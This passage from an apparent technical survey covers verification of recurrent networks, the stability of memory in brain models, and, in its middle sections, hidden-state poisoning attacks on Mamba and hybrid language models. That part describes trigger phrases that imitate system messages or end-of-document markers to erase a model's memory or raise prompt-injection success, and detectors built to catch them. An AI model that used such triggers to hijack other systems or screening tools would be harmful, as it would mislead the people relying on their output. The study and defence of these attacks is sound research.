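Every LSTM unit has three such products at each step, so a network with 32 units reading 28 steps has 2,688. The 2020 paper's verifier, Prover, chooses the planes by sampling points on the surface and minimising their total distance to each plane. It then shifts any plane that cuts through the surface. Prover gave tighter limits than POPQORN for every part of the image, but the comparison used only ten images because POPQORN was slow. Prover's running time still grew with the number of units and steps. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports that another tool, Cert-RNN, was at least 19 times faster than POPQORN and gave tighter limits.

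In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing the planes to minimise both the volume between them and the surface area of the enclosed shape. Solving for the upper and lower planes separately would give the same result, because each plane has its own constraints and its own share of the total in their formula, yet they argue that earlier methods lose precision by choosing the planes separately. The real differences from earlier methods are that the volume does not depend on sampled points and that the area term discourages steeply tilted planes. Their tool, DeepPrism, can also divide the region under the surface into smaller pieces and combine the resulting planes. They report higher verification accuracy than earlier tools in image classification, speech recognition and sentiment analysis.

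Lin and Hong reduce the error by splitting cases. When a ReLU unit's input could be positive or negative, their method analyses the two cases separately, and the function is exactly linear in each. In their worked example, the right class has a lower limit of 0.18 and the closest competing class has an upper limit of 0.21, so the first attempt fails to prove the input safe. Splitting one unit at the first step changes these limits to 0.23 and 0.19 in one case, and to 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The right class stays ahead in both cases, which proves that the original input is safe.

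Splitting 20 units can create about a million cases, so the choice of units matters. Lin and Hong rank units by their estimated influence on the score and split the most influential ones, earliest first, because an early split tightens all the later bounds. On image sequences and pen strokes, this method certified more inputs than bound propagation alone, but the computation it needed grew with sequence length and the number of splits.

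### Invariants instead of unrolling

Unrolling is of little use for a monitor that runs for months. Instead, a verifier can look for an invariant, which is a set of states, or of differences between states, that the network cannot leave under any allowed input. It must prove that the starting state is in the set and that one update from anywhere in the set gives a state that is also in the set. By induction, the network then stays in the set for input sequences of every length.

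In the two-unit example, a disc of possible errors with radius 4.83ε is an invariant. One step shrinks the radius to 3.41ε, and the new input errors add at most 1.41ε. The same disc works if the units use tanh, because tanh cannot enlarge a difference. No square with sides parallel to the axes works, because the update can push its edge outwards by ε however large the square is. The difficult part is therefore finding a suitable shape, and failing to find one does not show that the network is unsafe. An invariant can also be too large to be useful if it includes states that would lead to the wrong output.

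Invariants can prove robustness for networks that are not contracting. For example, the tanh unit with a weight of 1.1 stores one of two values. If input errors never exceed 0.02, any state of at least 0.3 is followed by a state of at least tanh(0.33 − 0.02), which is just over 0.3. A positive value stored at about 0.5 therefore stays positive forever, whether the errors are random or chosen by an adversary.

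## Inputs that erase the memory of recurrent language models

A few words in a document can make a language model forget what came before them. A test for instability would not detect this failure, because no error grows inside the network. State-space models are vulnerable to it because each token determines how much of the old state the model keeps.

### Why fixed-size states returned

Most language models are Transformers, which use attention. For each new token, an attention layer compares a query with a stored key for every earlier token and mixes the values that belong to the best matches. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache. Ten times as much text needs ten times the cache and about a hundred times as many comparisons. A recurrent layer's state stays the same size however long the text is.

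In IBM's *Hybrid thinking*, Kate Soule, who directs product management for the company's models, reports memory reductions "as large as 70%", though this is the manufacturer's own figure. However, a fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of a long text, and pure state-space models are poor at copying passages and looking up exact items. Developers therefore usually build hybrids that combine state-space and attention layers.

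Several hybrids are in commercial use. IBM's Granite 4.0 is mostly Mamba-2 layers with an occasional attention layer, and Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0* lists versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family has up to 550 billion parameters and accepts a million tokens. The newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is tagged "nemotron_h", which suggests it belongs to the same line. Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side within each block instead of alternating them. *SpectralShift* (2026) also lists MiniMax-01, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, whose recurrent layers use linear attention, a close relative of the state-space update.

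### How one token can clear the state

For a single coordinate of the state with a decay rate of 1, Mamba's update is

h(t) = e^(−Δ) h(t−1) + (1 − e^(−Δ)) B x(t)

This is the leaky update with α = 1 − e^(−Δ), where the step size Δ is always positive and depends on the current token. The coordinate keeps 99 per cent of its old value if Δ is 0.01, but only 0.7 per cent if Δ is 5.

The factors multiply across tokens, so the fraction that survives depends only on the sum of the step sizes. One token with Δ = 5 therefore erases as much as 500 tokens with Δ = 0.01. This selectivity helps the model ignore filler and clear its state when a new subject begins, but it also gives whoever writes the text some control over what the model retains.

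An attention layer can go back to an earlier token, but a recurrent layer has only its state. After four tokens with Δ = 5, the old content has shrunk to about two billionths of its original size. In 32-bit arithmetic, that is too small to change the state when added to the new content, so no later input can restore it.

When two copies of the layer receive the same text, each token multiplies the difference between their states by e^(−Δ). The layer's Lyapunov exponent is therefore minus the average Δ, which makes the layer contracting rather than chaotic. An attack that raises Δ makes the exponent more negative. As in the one-unit network with w = 0.9, the same forgetting removes both disturbances and stored facts.

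Each coordinate in Mamba-1 has its own decay rate, so slow coordinates can keep their contents through an attack that clears the fast ones. Mamba-2 uses one decay factor for a whole group of coordinates, so a factor near zero clears the entire group, but an attacker has to do this in many groups at once.

### The poisoning experiments

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, January 2026) describes short phrases, called triggers, meant to exploit this update. The paper first proves that such phrases can exist. If every token in a trigger leaves at most a fraction ρ of the state, then L tokens leave at most ρ^L. With ρ = 0.1, three tokens shrink the old state to at most a thousandth of its size, and the last token's contribution can then outweigh it.

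Every token leaves only a fraction of the earlier memory, so any text erases it if the text is long enough. The proof therefore does not distinguish an attack from ordinary forgetting. Experiments are needed to determine whether a short phrase can erase as much as hundreds of ordinary tokens.

The ROBENCH-25 benchmark uses 120 abstracts of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, chosen because the models could not have seen them in training. Each abstract has two true-or-false questions, one whose answer is true and one whose answer is false. GPT-5 wrote the questions and a person checked them. The model reads the abstract, then a trigger, then up to six unrelated abstracts, and then the questions. Some prompts open with a warning to disregard any instruction to forget, and some include a reminder, just before the questions, of which abstract matters.

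The seven triggers are in ordinary language. Most imitate a system message or an answer the model has already finished. An attacker can write them without access to the weights.

The main comparison is between Mamba and Pythia, a pure Transformer of the same size (2.8 billion parameters) trained on the same data. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the reminder and six unrelated abstracts, the only setting with results for all six models. These figures are converted from the published scores, which count any accuracy below 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, as 50.

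| Model | Type | No trigger | Average of seven triggers | Worst trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | State-space | 63.8 | 58.3 | 54.2 |
| Mamba-2 | State-space | 55.8 | 56.7 | 52.9 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 94.6 | 96.3 | 84.2 |
| Pythia | Transformer | 52.9 | 54.3 | 50.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 100 | 99.9 | 99.6 |

Without the reminder, Mamba's accuracy fell from 62.1 to 54.5 per cent on average. Le Mercier and colleagues report this as a drop of 62 per cent, because their score measures how far accuracy exceeds guessing. Both figures are correct, but Mamba was right little more than six times in ten to begin with, so the second figure alone could wrongly suggest that a capable model lost most of its memory. The effect is probably still real, because across all four combinations of warning and reminder, five of the seven triggers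 lowered accuracy significantly, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

Pythia is a weak control because it performed close to chance before the attack, so the attack could hardly make it worse. SmolLM3 is a somewhat better control, but unlike Mamba, it was trained to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open Mamba model of that size with such training, so it has not yet been possible to run an experiment that separates the effect of recurrence from the effect of training.

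The seven triggers did not consistently harm Mamba-2. Le Mercier and colleagues then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, propose new triggers, guided by the scores of earlier ones. Of 95 triggers, 37 reduced Mamba-2 to guessing, which they call a total collapse. But guessing on 240 questions will often give a score anywhere between 44 and 56 per cent, a range that includes Mamba-2's 55.8 per cent without a trigger. The search also kept making small changes to its best triggers, so the 37 successes are not independent. Mamba-2 may well be vulnerable, but these results are weak evidence of it because the model could barely do the task without a trigger.

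### Is erasure the cause?

Le Mercier and colleagues directly tested the theory, which concerns the state of the first layer. They searched for six-token triggers that would make the first layer's state after an abstract and the trigger resemble its state after the trigger alone. The best trigger gave a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 would mean the two states pointed in exactly the same direction), so almost nothing of the abstract remained in the first layer.

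However, when they searched more thoroughly and pushed the similarity even higher, most of the resulting strings did less damage on the benchmark than the ordinary phrases. Clearing the first layer is evidently not enough, perhaps because Mamba has 64 layers, each with its own state.

The reminder raised Mamba's average accuracy under attack by 3.8 points, from 54.5 to 58.3 per cent, compared with 1.7 points when there was no trigger. A reminder that comes after the trigger cannot restore erased information. If the larger gain is more than noise, some of the abstract had survived, and part of the lost accuracy came from a failure to use it.

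The phrase's form seems to matter more than its meaning. A fake answer claiming that the preceding text was unsafe and gone lowered Mamba's score by 7.5 points, and a version claiming that the text was safe and stored still lowered it by 5.4. This may be because Mamba learned in training to clear its state between documents or exchanges, and a fake answer resembles such a boundary.

A trigger that contains the special marker for the end of a document fits this explanation. It reduced both Mamba and Jamba to guessing, although Jamba, which has 52 billion parameters, had resisted all seven ordinary phrases. The trigger also took Pythia, a Transformer with no recurrent state to poison, to zero on the study's scale, though the study's abstract contrasts the collapse with the resilience of pure Transformers. Three Transformers trained to follow instructions resisted the trigger, and the marker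 did not affect Nemotron-3-Nano. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that this trigger probably exploits more than recurrence.

They therefore base their case against Jamba on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model processes. Jamba followed the hidden instruction in 49 per cent of cases when the instruction stood alone, and in 74 per cent when trigger-like phrases preceded it. The same phrases raised the rate from 40 to 51 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a pure Transformer, and lowered it from 27 to 17 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

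These results do not show that a damaged recurrent state is what makes Jamba easier to hijack, because the two Llamas, both Transformers, differ from each other about as much as either differs from Jamba. When the phrases are considered separately, a fake answer multiplied the hijacking rate by 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama, and slightly lowered it for the smaller Llama. The larger Llama did better overall because a plain instruction to ignore earlier text made it less likely to obey the attacker.

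### What a hybrid could lose

Jamba and Nemotron-3-Nano answer factual questions almost perfectly under most triggers, but this may be weak evidence about their recurrent layers. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, a passage to read, then deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question.

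The models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their usual accuracy at retrieving exact items when they had only the cache, but retrieved none when they had only the recurrent state. When instructed to answer in a particular language, they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal performance with only the recurrent state and about 1 per cent with only the cache. A model with only the cache could correctly name the language it was supposed to use, but continued to answer in English.

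Deleting half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one passage with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer's facts came from the first passage and its language came from the second.

A benchmark of factual questions could therefore miss the damage that matters most in a hybrid. An attack that cleared the recurrent state might leave every fact retrievable but make the model stop following an instruction about its language or role. Le Mercier and colleagues warn that the model could also drop a rule about confidentiality, but this remains untested.

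The division of labour between recurrent layers and attention is also incomplete. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the recurrent layers in hybrids help to build the query that attention then uses to search. This is compatible with the deletion experiment, in which the recurrent layers lost the passage but still processed the question normally. However, it suggests that a trigger next to the question could do more harm than one several pages earlier.

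For ordinary use, ROBENCH-25 supports only the conclusion that short phrases can reduce recall in a small state-space model without instruction training. It does not test open-ended writing, long conversations or software agents. But its scenario is realistic, because programs that screen job applications or summarise papers process text whose writers may want to influence the result.

### Signs inside the network

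If a trigger disturbs the network's activity in a recognisable way, software could warn users before they rely on the answer. Le Mercier and colleagues measured the size of each Mamba layer's output just after the trigger and compared it with accuracy. In layers 28 to 37, accuracy was lower when outputs were larger, and they report a correlation of −0.97 for layer 29.

The correlation of −0.97 appears to rest on a mistake. The published measurements give this value only if the trigger with the largest output has a score of zero. According to an appendix to the study, that trigger gets a zero when a simple extraction method cuts off the first letter of each answer, so that a correct "True" becomes "rue" and counts as wrong. With the corrected score, the correlation is about −0.1.

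Leaving that trigger out gives a correlation of about −0.94 over the other seven conditions, so the signal may still have some value. But the phrase that disturbed layer 29 most did not harm the answers, which suggests that a large output can indicate unusual text as well as lost memory. A search for strings that maximise the output of layer 29 found one that reduced Mamba's accuracy to about 56 per cent, which supports a real link between large outputs and lost memory.

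In *CLASP*, the same group (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) built a detector on such signals. They took 2,483 résumés and made two altered copies of each, one with triggers and one with harmless phrases in the same places. A Mamba model processes each résumé, and a separate classifier uses the model's pattern of activity at each token to predict whether that token belongs to a trigger. The detector can check text before it reaches any language model, without changes to that model.

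When the triggers were like those in training, the detector caught 99.4 per cent of the poisoned résumés. Its published precision implies that it also wrongly flagged about 0.4 per cent of the clean ones. If one résumé in a thousand were poisoned, it would raise about four false alarms for each attack it caught. In the hardest test, which used a group of triggers unlike those in training, it caught 83 per cent of the poisoned résumés and wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the clean ones. Le Mercier and colleagues chose the alarm threshold on the same data they used for evaluation, so these rates are somewhat optimistic.

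Le Mercier and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it, and such adaptive attackers defeated most of the defences that Rosenberg and colleagues tried on malware detectors. Semicolons and the word "I" often triggered false alarms, which could penalise applicants for their writing style. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every flagged document.

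*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors the decay factors and raises an alarm when they fall. In tests on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, an attack that used the model's weights lowered the average factor from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy from 72 to 20 per cent. A monitor on one layer caught only 30 per cent of attacks designed to evade it, while one that combined all 24 layers did much better.

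These results need independent confirmation. An accuracy of 72 per cent is surprisingly high for such a small model on tasks that include mathematics and programming. Bonetto also finds that accuracy exceeds 80 per cent when the factor is naturally above 0.95, yet drops to 2 per cent when an intervention caps it at 0.99 in a single layer. As of October 2026, no other group seems to have repeated the ROBENCH-25 experiments.

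A more direct defence would be to limit Δ. If Δ could never exceed 0.1, ten tokens could erase at most 63 per cent of a coordinate with a decay rate of 1. But the model would also be slow to clear its state when it should, for example between two unrelated documents.

### Adversarial training

Another approach is to train the network on attacked inputs. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this with small networks that classified images one pixel at a time. They used TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. S4, DSS and S5 are earlier state-space designs whose decay rates do not depend on the input, and Mega adds attention to a simple state-space layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The final test used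 AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks.

| Model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 | 63.9 | 30.6 |
| DSS | 76.0 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 70.3 | 57.7 | 26.6 |
| Mamba | 72.6 | 60.9 | 29.9 |
| Mega | 79.1 | 71.0 | 37.5 |

After ordinary training, every model scored below 1 per cent under attack. Adversarial training raised these scores a great deal but lowered scores on clean images by 8 to 15 points. Mamba's selective update brought no clear advantage. Qi and colleagues explain that fixed decay rates tie the output error to the network's parameters, so training can do little to reduce it. When the rates depend on the input, an attack changes them too, and the error can grow much larger.

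Researchers who tested S4 and Mega credit Mega's results to attention, which can rescale the error, and report that a simpler scaling step gives a similar benefit with less overfitting. Their results for handwritten digits complicate this explanation, because after the same kind of training S4 classified 89 per cent of attacked digits correctly and Mega only 11 per cent. A model trained against one attack can also still fail against another. With a different training method, S4 resisted the attack used in training 99.9 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on the digits under AutoAttack was 0.3 per cent.

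Later work on forecasting found smaller gains. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned a state-space model on attacks designed to escape a detector. For road traffic, the average error under attack fell by only 5 per cent. For river flow, the error under attack fell from 12.1 to 10.1, but the error without an attack fell further, from 10.6 to 7.4. The attack therefore added 2.7 to the error after the training, compared with 1.5 before it, and the improvement came from better forecasts in general.

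Both studies made small changes to numerical inputs. A poisoning phrase leaves the original text unchanged and adds tokens, each with its own step size, so resistance to small numerical changes is not evidence of resistance to poisoning phrases.

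## Small weight changes in networks that store continuous values

The attacks on Mamba changed the text but not the weights. In a brain, synaptic weights change with learning and also fluctuate spontaneously, so a network that models a brain has to keep working when its weights are slightly wrong. This is hardest for networks that store a continuous value, such as an angle.

A system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations leave its qualitative behaviour unchanged, including the number and type of its resting states. The tanh unit with a weight of 1.1 is structurally stable, because it still has two stable values when the weight is 1.11. The linear unit with a weight of 1 is not structurally stable, because at any other weight near 1 its state either decays to zero or grows without limit.

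Continuous attractors have the same weakness. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) defines a continuous attractor as a manifold (a smooth line, ring or surface) on which every state is at rest and to which nearby states return. A disturbance that moves the network off the manifold dies away, but one that moves it along the manifold leaves it in a new resting state, which represents a different value.

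### Eye position and head direction

A brief command moves the eyes, which then stay in their new position. A brainstem circuit called the oculomotor integrator adds up eye-velocity commands to produce an eye-position command, which it holds until the next movement. The activity of a single neuron would soon fade, but according to *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation*, researchers think that positive feedback within the circuit offsets this decay.

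Seung proposed in 1996 that the circuit is a line attractor, a continuous attractor in the shape of a line. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* describes a version with two populations of neurons, one on each side of the brain. Plotting one population's activity against the other's gives a line. At one end, the left population is strongly active and the right is nearly silent, and at the other end the reverse is true. Each point on the line is a stable pattern of firing that holds the eyes at one angle.

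Head direction is circular, so models of it arrange neurons in a ring. Each neuron prefers one heading, excites neurons with similar preferences and inhibits the rest. A bump of activity forms, and its position on the ring represents the heading. If the connections follow the same pattern at every point on the ring, no position is favoured and the bump stays where it is.

Other cells, called shifters, move the bump when the animal turns. *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) analyses a trained network in which clockwise shifters excite compass units that prefer headings further clockwise and inhibit those that prefer headings further counterclockwise. The same kind of asymmetry appears in the fruit fly's brain and in models from the 1990s.

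Khona and Fiete (2021) explain in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* that a line attractor made of nearly linear neurons needs feedback of exactly the right strength to cancel the decay. A ring attractor tolerates a range of feedback strengths but needs symmetric wiring, and it breaks up into separate resting states if the symmetry is damaged enough.

### The fine-tuning objection

The objection to these models is that a network can store a continuous value in this way only if its weights are exactly right, and that the weights in a brain never are, because they keep changing. If both premises are true, continuous attractors cannot explain how a brain stores continuous values.

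Few researchers dispute the second premise. The first is true of the attractor as a mathematical object, since almost any change to the weights destroys it. But the objection holds only if losing the attractor also makes the memory fail within the few seconds that an animal uses it.

Experiments on brains cannot easily show whether the attractor is exact. Khona and Fiete list three signs of a continuous attractor: activity stays close to a small set of states, returns there after a disturbance, and persists without input. They conclude that the brain certainly uses such attractors. However, a network whose activity drifts very slowly would show the same three signs during a short recording.

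### A line attractor with two units

Ságodi and colleagues use a network small enough to solve by hand. Its two units obey

dh/dt = −h + max(0, W h + b), with W = [0, −1; −1, 0] and b = [1; 1]

with time measured in units of the time constant. Each unit inhibits the other and receives a constant input of 1. While both units are active,

dh₁/dt = 1 − h₁ − h₂

dh₂/dt = 1 − h₁ − h₂

Both rates are zero wherever h₁ + h₂ = 1, so every point on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a resting state.

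Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the activities returns to 1 at a rate of 2. Subtracting them shows that the difference, h₁ − h₂, never changes. The eigenvalues are therefore −2 across the line and 0 along it, and the difference can store any value between −1 and 1.

Now suppose that both inhibitory weights change by 1 per cent. If they become −0.99, the difference obeys

d(h₁ − h₂)/dt = −0.01 (h₁ − h₂)

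The line collapses to one stable state, where both activities are about 0.503, and the zero eigenvalue becomes −0.01. If the weights become −1.01, the eigenvalue is +0.01 and the middle state is unstable. The difference between the activities then grows until one of them reaches zero, so the two stable states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows how a stored difference of 0.4 changes.

| Inhibitory weights | After 10 time constants | After 100 | After 500 |
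|---|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −1.01 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the long run, the first network loses the stored value, the second keeps it, and the third keeps only which unit was more active. But after 10 time constants, the three networks differ by only about a tenth of the stored value.

A mismatch between the inputs also destroys the line. If b is [1.01; 1], the difference drifts upwards at a steady 0.01 per time constant until it reaches one end. Ságodi and colleagues also considered random changes to all four entries of W, including the two zeros. Three quarters of these changes leave one stable state and a quarter leave two.

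### Why a slow manifold survives

In all these cases, the network still moves quickly to a line and then slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues explain this with the persistent manifold theorem, which Fenichel proved for dynamical systems in general. It concerns a system dh/dt = F(h) with a continuous attractor M, and requires that

- F is sufficiently smooth;
- M is connected and compact, which here means that it is in one piece, has a limited size and includes any end points;
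- M is normally hyperbolic, so disturbances off M die away at no less than some fixed rate, while those along M neither grow nor shrink.

A small change to the network gives dh/dt = F(h) + ε p(h), where p has a maximum size of 1. If ε is small enough, the new system has a manifold with the same shape as M, at a distance from it roughly proportional to ε. Nearby states still return to this manifold, and states on it stay on it, except possibly at an edge. States on the manifold no longer have to be at rest, but they move along it at a speed of order ε, so it is called a slow manifold.

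The reason is that the change has an opponent in one direction and none in the other. Off the manifold, the original network pulls the state back strongly, so a small push only moves the balance point a little. Along the manifold, nothing resists the push, and the state drifts. With weights of −0.99, the line moves from h₁ + h₂ = 1 to h₁ + h₂ = 1.005, the pull towards it weakens from 2 to 1.99, and the stored difference drifts at no more than about 0.01 per time constant. (The max function has a corner, so the two-unit network is not smooth. Ságodi and colleagues point out that the theorem then needs the line to attract all states, which it does.)

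A limit on the speed gives a limit on the error:

average of |h(t) − h(0)| ≤ t × v

where v is the highest speed anywhere on the manifold and the average is over all the stored values. With v = 0.01, the stored difference in the example is wrong by at most 0.1 after 10 time constants. After 200, the bound is 2, which is the full range, so it no longer says anything.

Conversely, if a network has an attracting slow manifold with a top speed of v, some change to its equations no larger than v will stop all movement on the manifold and create a continuous attractor. The drift speed therefore measures how far the network is from having a continuous attractor.

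Larger models behave the same way. Ságodi and colleagues made random changes to the weights of a six-neuron model of the fly's compass, which broke its ring of resting states into 2 to 12 separate ones. The number depended on the pattern of the changes and hardly on their size. This makes sense because doubling a small change roughly doubles the drift everywhere without moving the points where the drift is zero.

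Some networks do not meet the requirement that disturbances off the manifold die away. Ságodi and colleagues also examined networks of ten tanh units built by a method that fixes the behaviour at only three points on the ring. Nudging the activity out of the plane of the ring by 0.00001 typically sent it away from the ring permanently.

### Drift in trained networks

The theorem describes what lies close to a continuous attractor, but a trained network might store an angle in a different way. To find out, Ságodi and colleagues trained plain networks with three different unit functions, LSTMs and GRUs. They trained ten of each kind at each of three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units, with half as many for LSTMs) and added noise to the state during training.

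In one task, the network received a changing angular velocity for 256 steps and had to output the total angle. In the other, it received the position of a target on a circle and had to output that position after a delay of 50 to 400 steps. To find the slow manifold, the researchers let each network run for 16 times the length of the task and kept the parts of its path where the activity moved at less than a thousandth of its top speed. They fitted a closed curve to these states and located the resting states at the points where the drift along the curve changed direction.

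The successful networks had a ring of states along which activity changed slowly. On most rings, stable and unstable resting states alternated, and the number of these states varied widely from network to network. Less often, the activity kept circulating slowly.

At 256 steps, the error in the stored angle stayed below the limit set by the fastest drift, as the theory predicts. In the long run, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of stable states. With eight evenly spaced stable states, a stored angle ends up at most 22.5 degrees from where it started, and about 11 degrees away on average. With 32, the average is about 3 degrees. Two networks could be equally accurate at 256 steps but differ greatly later, so a test at the trained length is a poor guide to accuracy over longer delays.

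These results show that training often produces slow rings, but three features of the experiment favoured them. Noise in the state during training favours networks that return to a manifold, the outputs were weighted sums of the activities, and the analysis excluded networks that had not learned the task well.

Network design also affects the drift. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) studies networks in which overall activity scales down each unit's activity. After training on a similar delay task, these networks had maximum drift speeds of only about 0.0001 to 0.001. At the lower speed, the linear bound limits the error to 0.04 after 400 units of time.

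### What is left of the objection

The reply refutes the first premise. A network can store a continuous value for a limited time without exact weights, and a model can be a useful description of a brain even if the brain never contains the ideal attractor. Ságodi and colleagues conclude that continuous attractors are "functionally robust".

That conclusion is too general, because the precision needed still depends on the delay. In the two-unit network, a weight error of δ makes the stored difference decay or grow with a time constant of τ/δ. If τ is 100 milliseconds and the error is 1 per cent, the memory lasts about 10 seconds. Keeping the value within 5 per cent for those 10 seconds requires weights within 0.05 per cent of the right value, and longer delays require proportionally more precision, as in the one-unit memory. Because the manifold survives, the error builds up gradually, but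 it can still become large.

The theorem also does not specify how small a weight change has to be. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, tested this in networks of more than 400 neurons each, built from maps of the compass circuit in four fruit flies. The maps fixed the connections and their relative strengths, while training set a gain for each neuron or each type of neuron. The networks had to hold a heading for 40 steps.

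Of the 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. Most had a ring that met criteria the researchers had registered in advance, and activity along the ring hardly grew or shrank. When the researchers made all the weights in eight of the networks 1 per cent stronger or weaker, the errors rose to between 10 and 28 degrees. A change of 2 per cent raised them to between 21 and 51 degrees; guessing would give an error of 90 degrees.

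This does not contradict the theorem. Each step in these networks covers one time constant, and over 40 steps a 1 per cent change would make the two-unit network lose a third of its stored difference. But if the time constant is 100 milliseconds, 40 steps last only four seconds, so the failure happens within the period that matters to an animal.

The severe damage from rescaling all of a ring's weights is more surprising, because rescaling would leave a perfectly symmetric ring symmetric. But a trained ring's connections are irregular. Training probably balanced these irregularities against one another, and the balance held only at the original weight strength.

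Yad and Nabila also trained networks with shuffled wiring. These networks stored headings on a distorted loop and were further from a true continuous attractor, but they were just as sensitive to a 1 per cent change in their weights. Being only approximately a continuous attractor therefore does not in itself make a network robust to small weight changes.

A uniform change is a severe test because every weight is wrong in the same direction, whereas independent errors partly cancel. If 10,000 synapses contribute equally to the feedback in a line attractor and each is wrong by a random 30 per cent, the total is typically wrong by only 0.3 per cent. Changes in temperature or in the chemicals that regulate neurons could shift many synapses together, so a brain may face both kinds of error.

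Networks can learn to tolerate weight changes. Yad and Nabila trained some with random changes to the weights, missing synapses and noise in the activity, but these networks lost precision as a result. The table gives the median errors in degrees.

| Noise level in training | Original weights | All weights 5% weaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 11.7 | 25 |
| 1 | 21.4 | 22 |

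At the highest level, a 5 per cent change made almost no difference, but the network was already wrong by more than 20 degrees. This part of the study was exploratory, with three training runs per level, and a different kind of noise might cost less. (Noise that continues while a network is running raises separate questions about the cost of an accurate memory.)

### Storing separate values

A network that only has to remember one of several options avoids the problem. Feng and Michel (2003), in *Robustness Analysis of a Class of Discrete-Time Systems*, proved that a resting state stays stable if the weights change by less than an amount that can be calculated in advance. Let A be the Jacobian at the resting state, with all its eigenvalues smaller than 1 in magnitude, and let P solve AᵀPA − P = −I. The resting state remains stable if the Jacobian changes by less than

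−‖A‖ + √(‖A‖² + 1/‖P‖)

provided that the resting state itself does not move too far. For a single unit, this simplifies to 1 − |A|. The tanh unit with a weight of 1.1 has a Jacobian of about 0.82 at its resting values, which leaves a margin of 0.18. A unit that stores a continuous value has a Jacobian of exactly 1, which leaves no margin at all.

Rutishauser and Douglas (2009), in *State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks*, simulated a larger example, connecting two groups of neurons in which excitatory neurons compete through a shared inhibitory one. A brief input to one neuron switches on a pattern of activity that continues after the input ends, and the strength of the input does not affect the final level of activity. The researchers added random noise to all the weights, with a standard deviation of up to 30 per cent of their normal values, and the memory persisted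 in all 100 trials at each noise level. Even at 60 per cent, it failed in fewer than a tenth of trials.

These figures overstate the network's tolerance for permanent errors. The simulation drew new noise ten times per time constant, so the errors largely averaged out before the activity could respond. Rutishauser and Douglas did not test fixed errors, but their equations show what would happen. The stored activity settles at

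T(β₁ − 1)/(1 + β₁β₂ − α − γ)

where T is the firing threshold, α is the strength with which each neuron excites itself, β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the connections from and to the inhibitory neuron, and γ connects the two groups. With their values (T = 0.5, α = 1.3, β₁ = 3, β₂ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1), the activity is 5. If α rises above 1.5, the denominator is no longer positive and the activity grows without limit. If α falls below 1.1, the activity becomes too weak to engage the inhibitory neuron and dies out. The network therefore tolerates a permanent error of about 15 per cent in α, half the figure for fluctuating noise but still far more than the compass networks could withstand.

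A brain could approximate a continuous value with many separate stable states, as most of the trained rings did. But the more states a ring of a given size has, the closer together they are, and the smaller the disturbance needed to move the memory from one to the next.

### Storing a value in an oscillation

In *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) propose storing continuous values in oscillations. Each oscillation follows a periodic attractor, a closed loop that the network's activity keeps travelling around. If the activity is pushed off the loop, it returns, but a push along the loop leaves it permanently ahead or behind. The timing of the oscillation, called its phase, can therefore store any angle.

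A small change to the weights slightly alters the loop's shape and speed but does not break it up into resting states. Park and colleagues also prefer oscillations for learning, because training gradients vanish in a network that settles into a resting state but neither vanish nor explode along a loop. They conjecture that periodic attractors, and combinations of several rhythms, are the only structures that both persist when the weights change and preserve gradients over any length of time.

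However, a phase can only be read by comparing it with a reference rhythm. If a weight change makes the oscillation 0.1 per cent faster than the reference, the stored angle drifts by 36 degrees over 100 cycles, which takes ten seconds at ten cycles per second. A fixed readout would then give the wrong angle, although the information is still in the network and a readout corrected for the new speed could recover it. A fixed readout therefore still requires fine-tuning, in this case of the speeds of the two rhythms. Ságodi and colleagues add that such a memory may need a nonlinear readout.

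### How a brain might stay tuned

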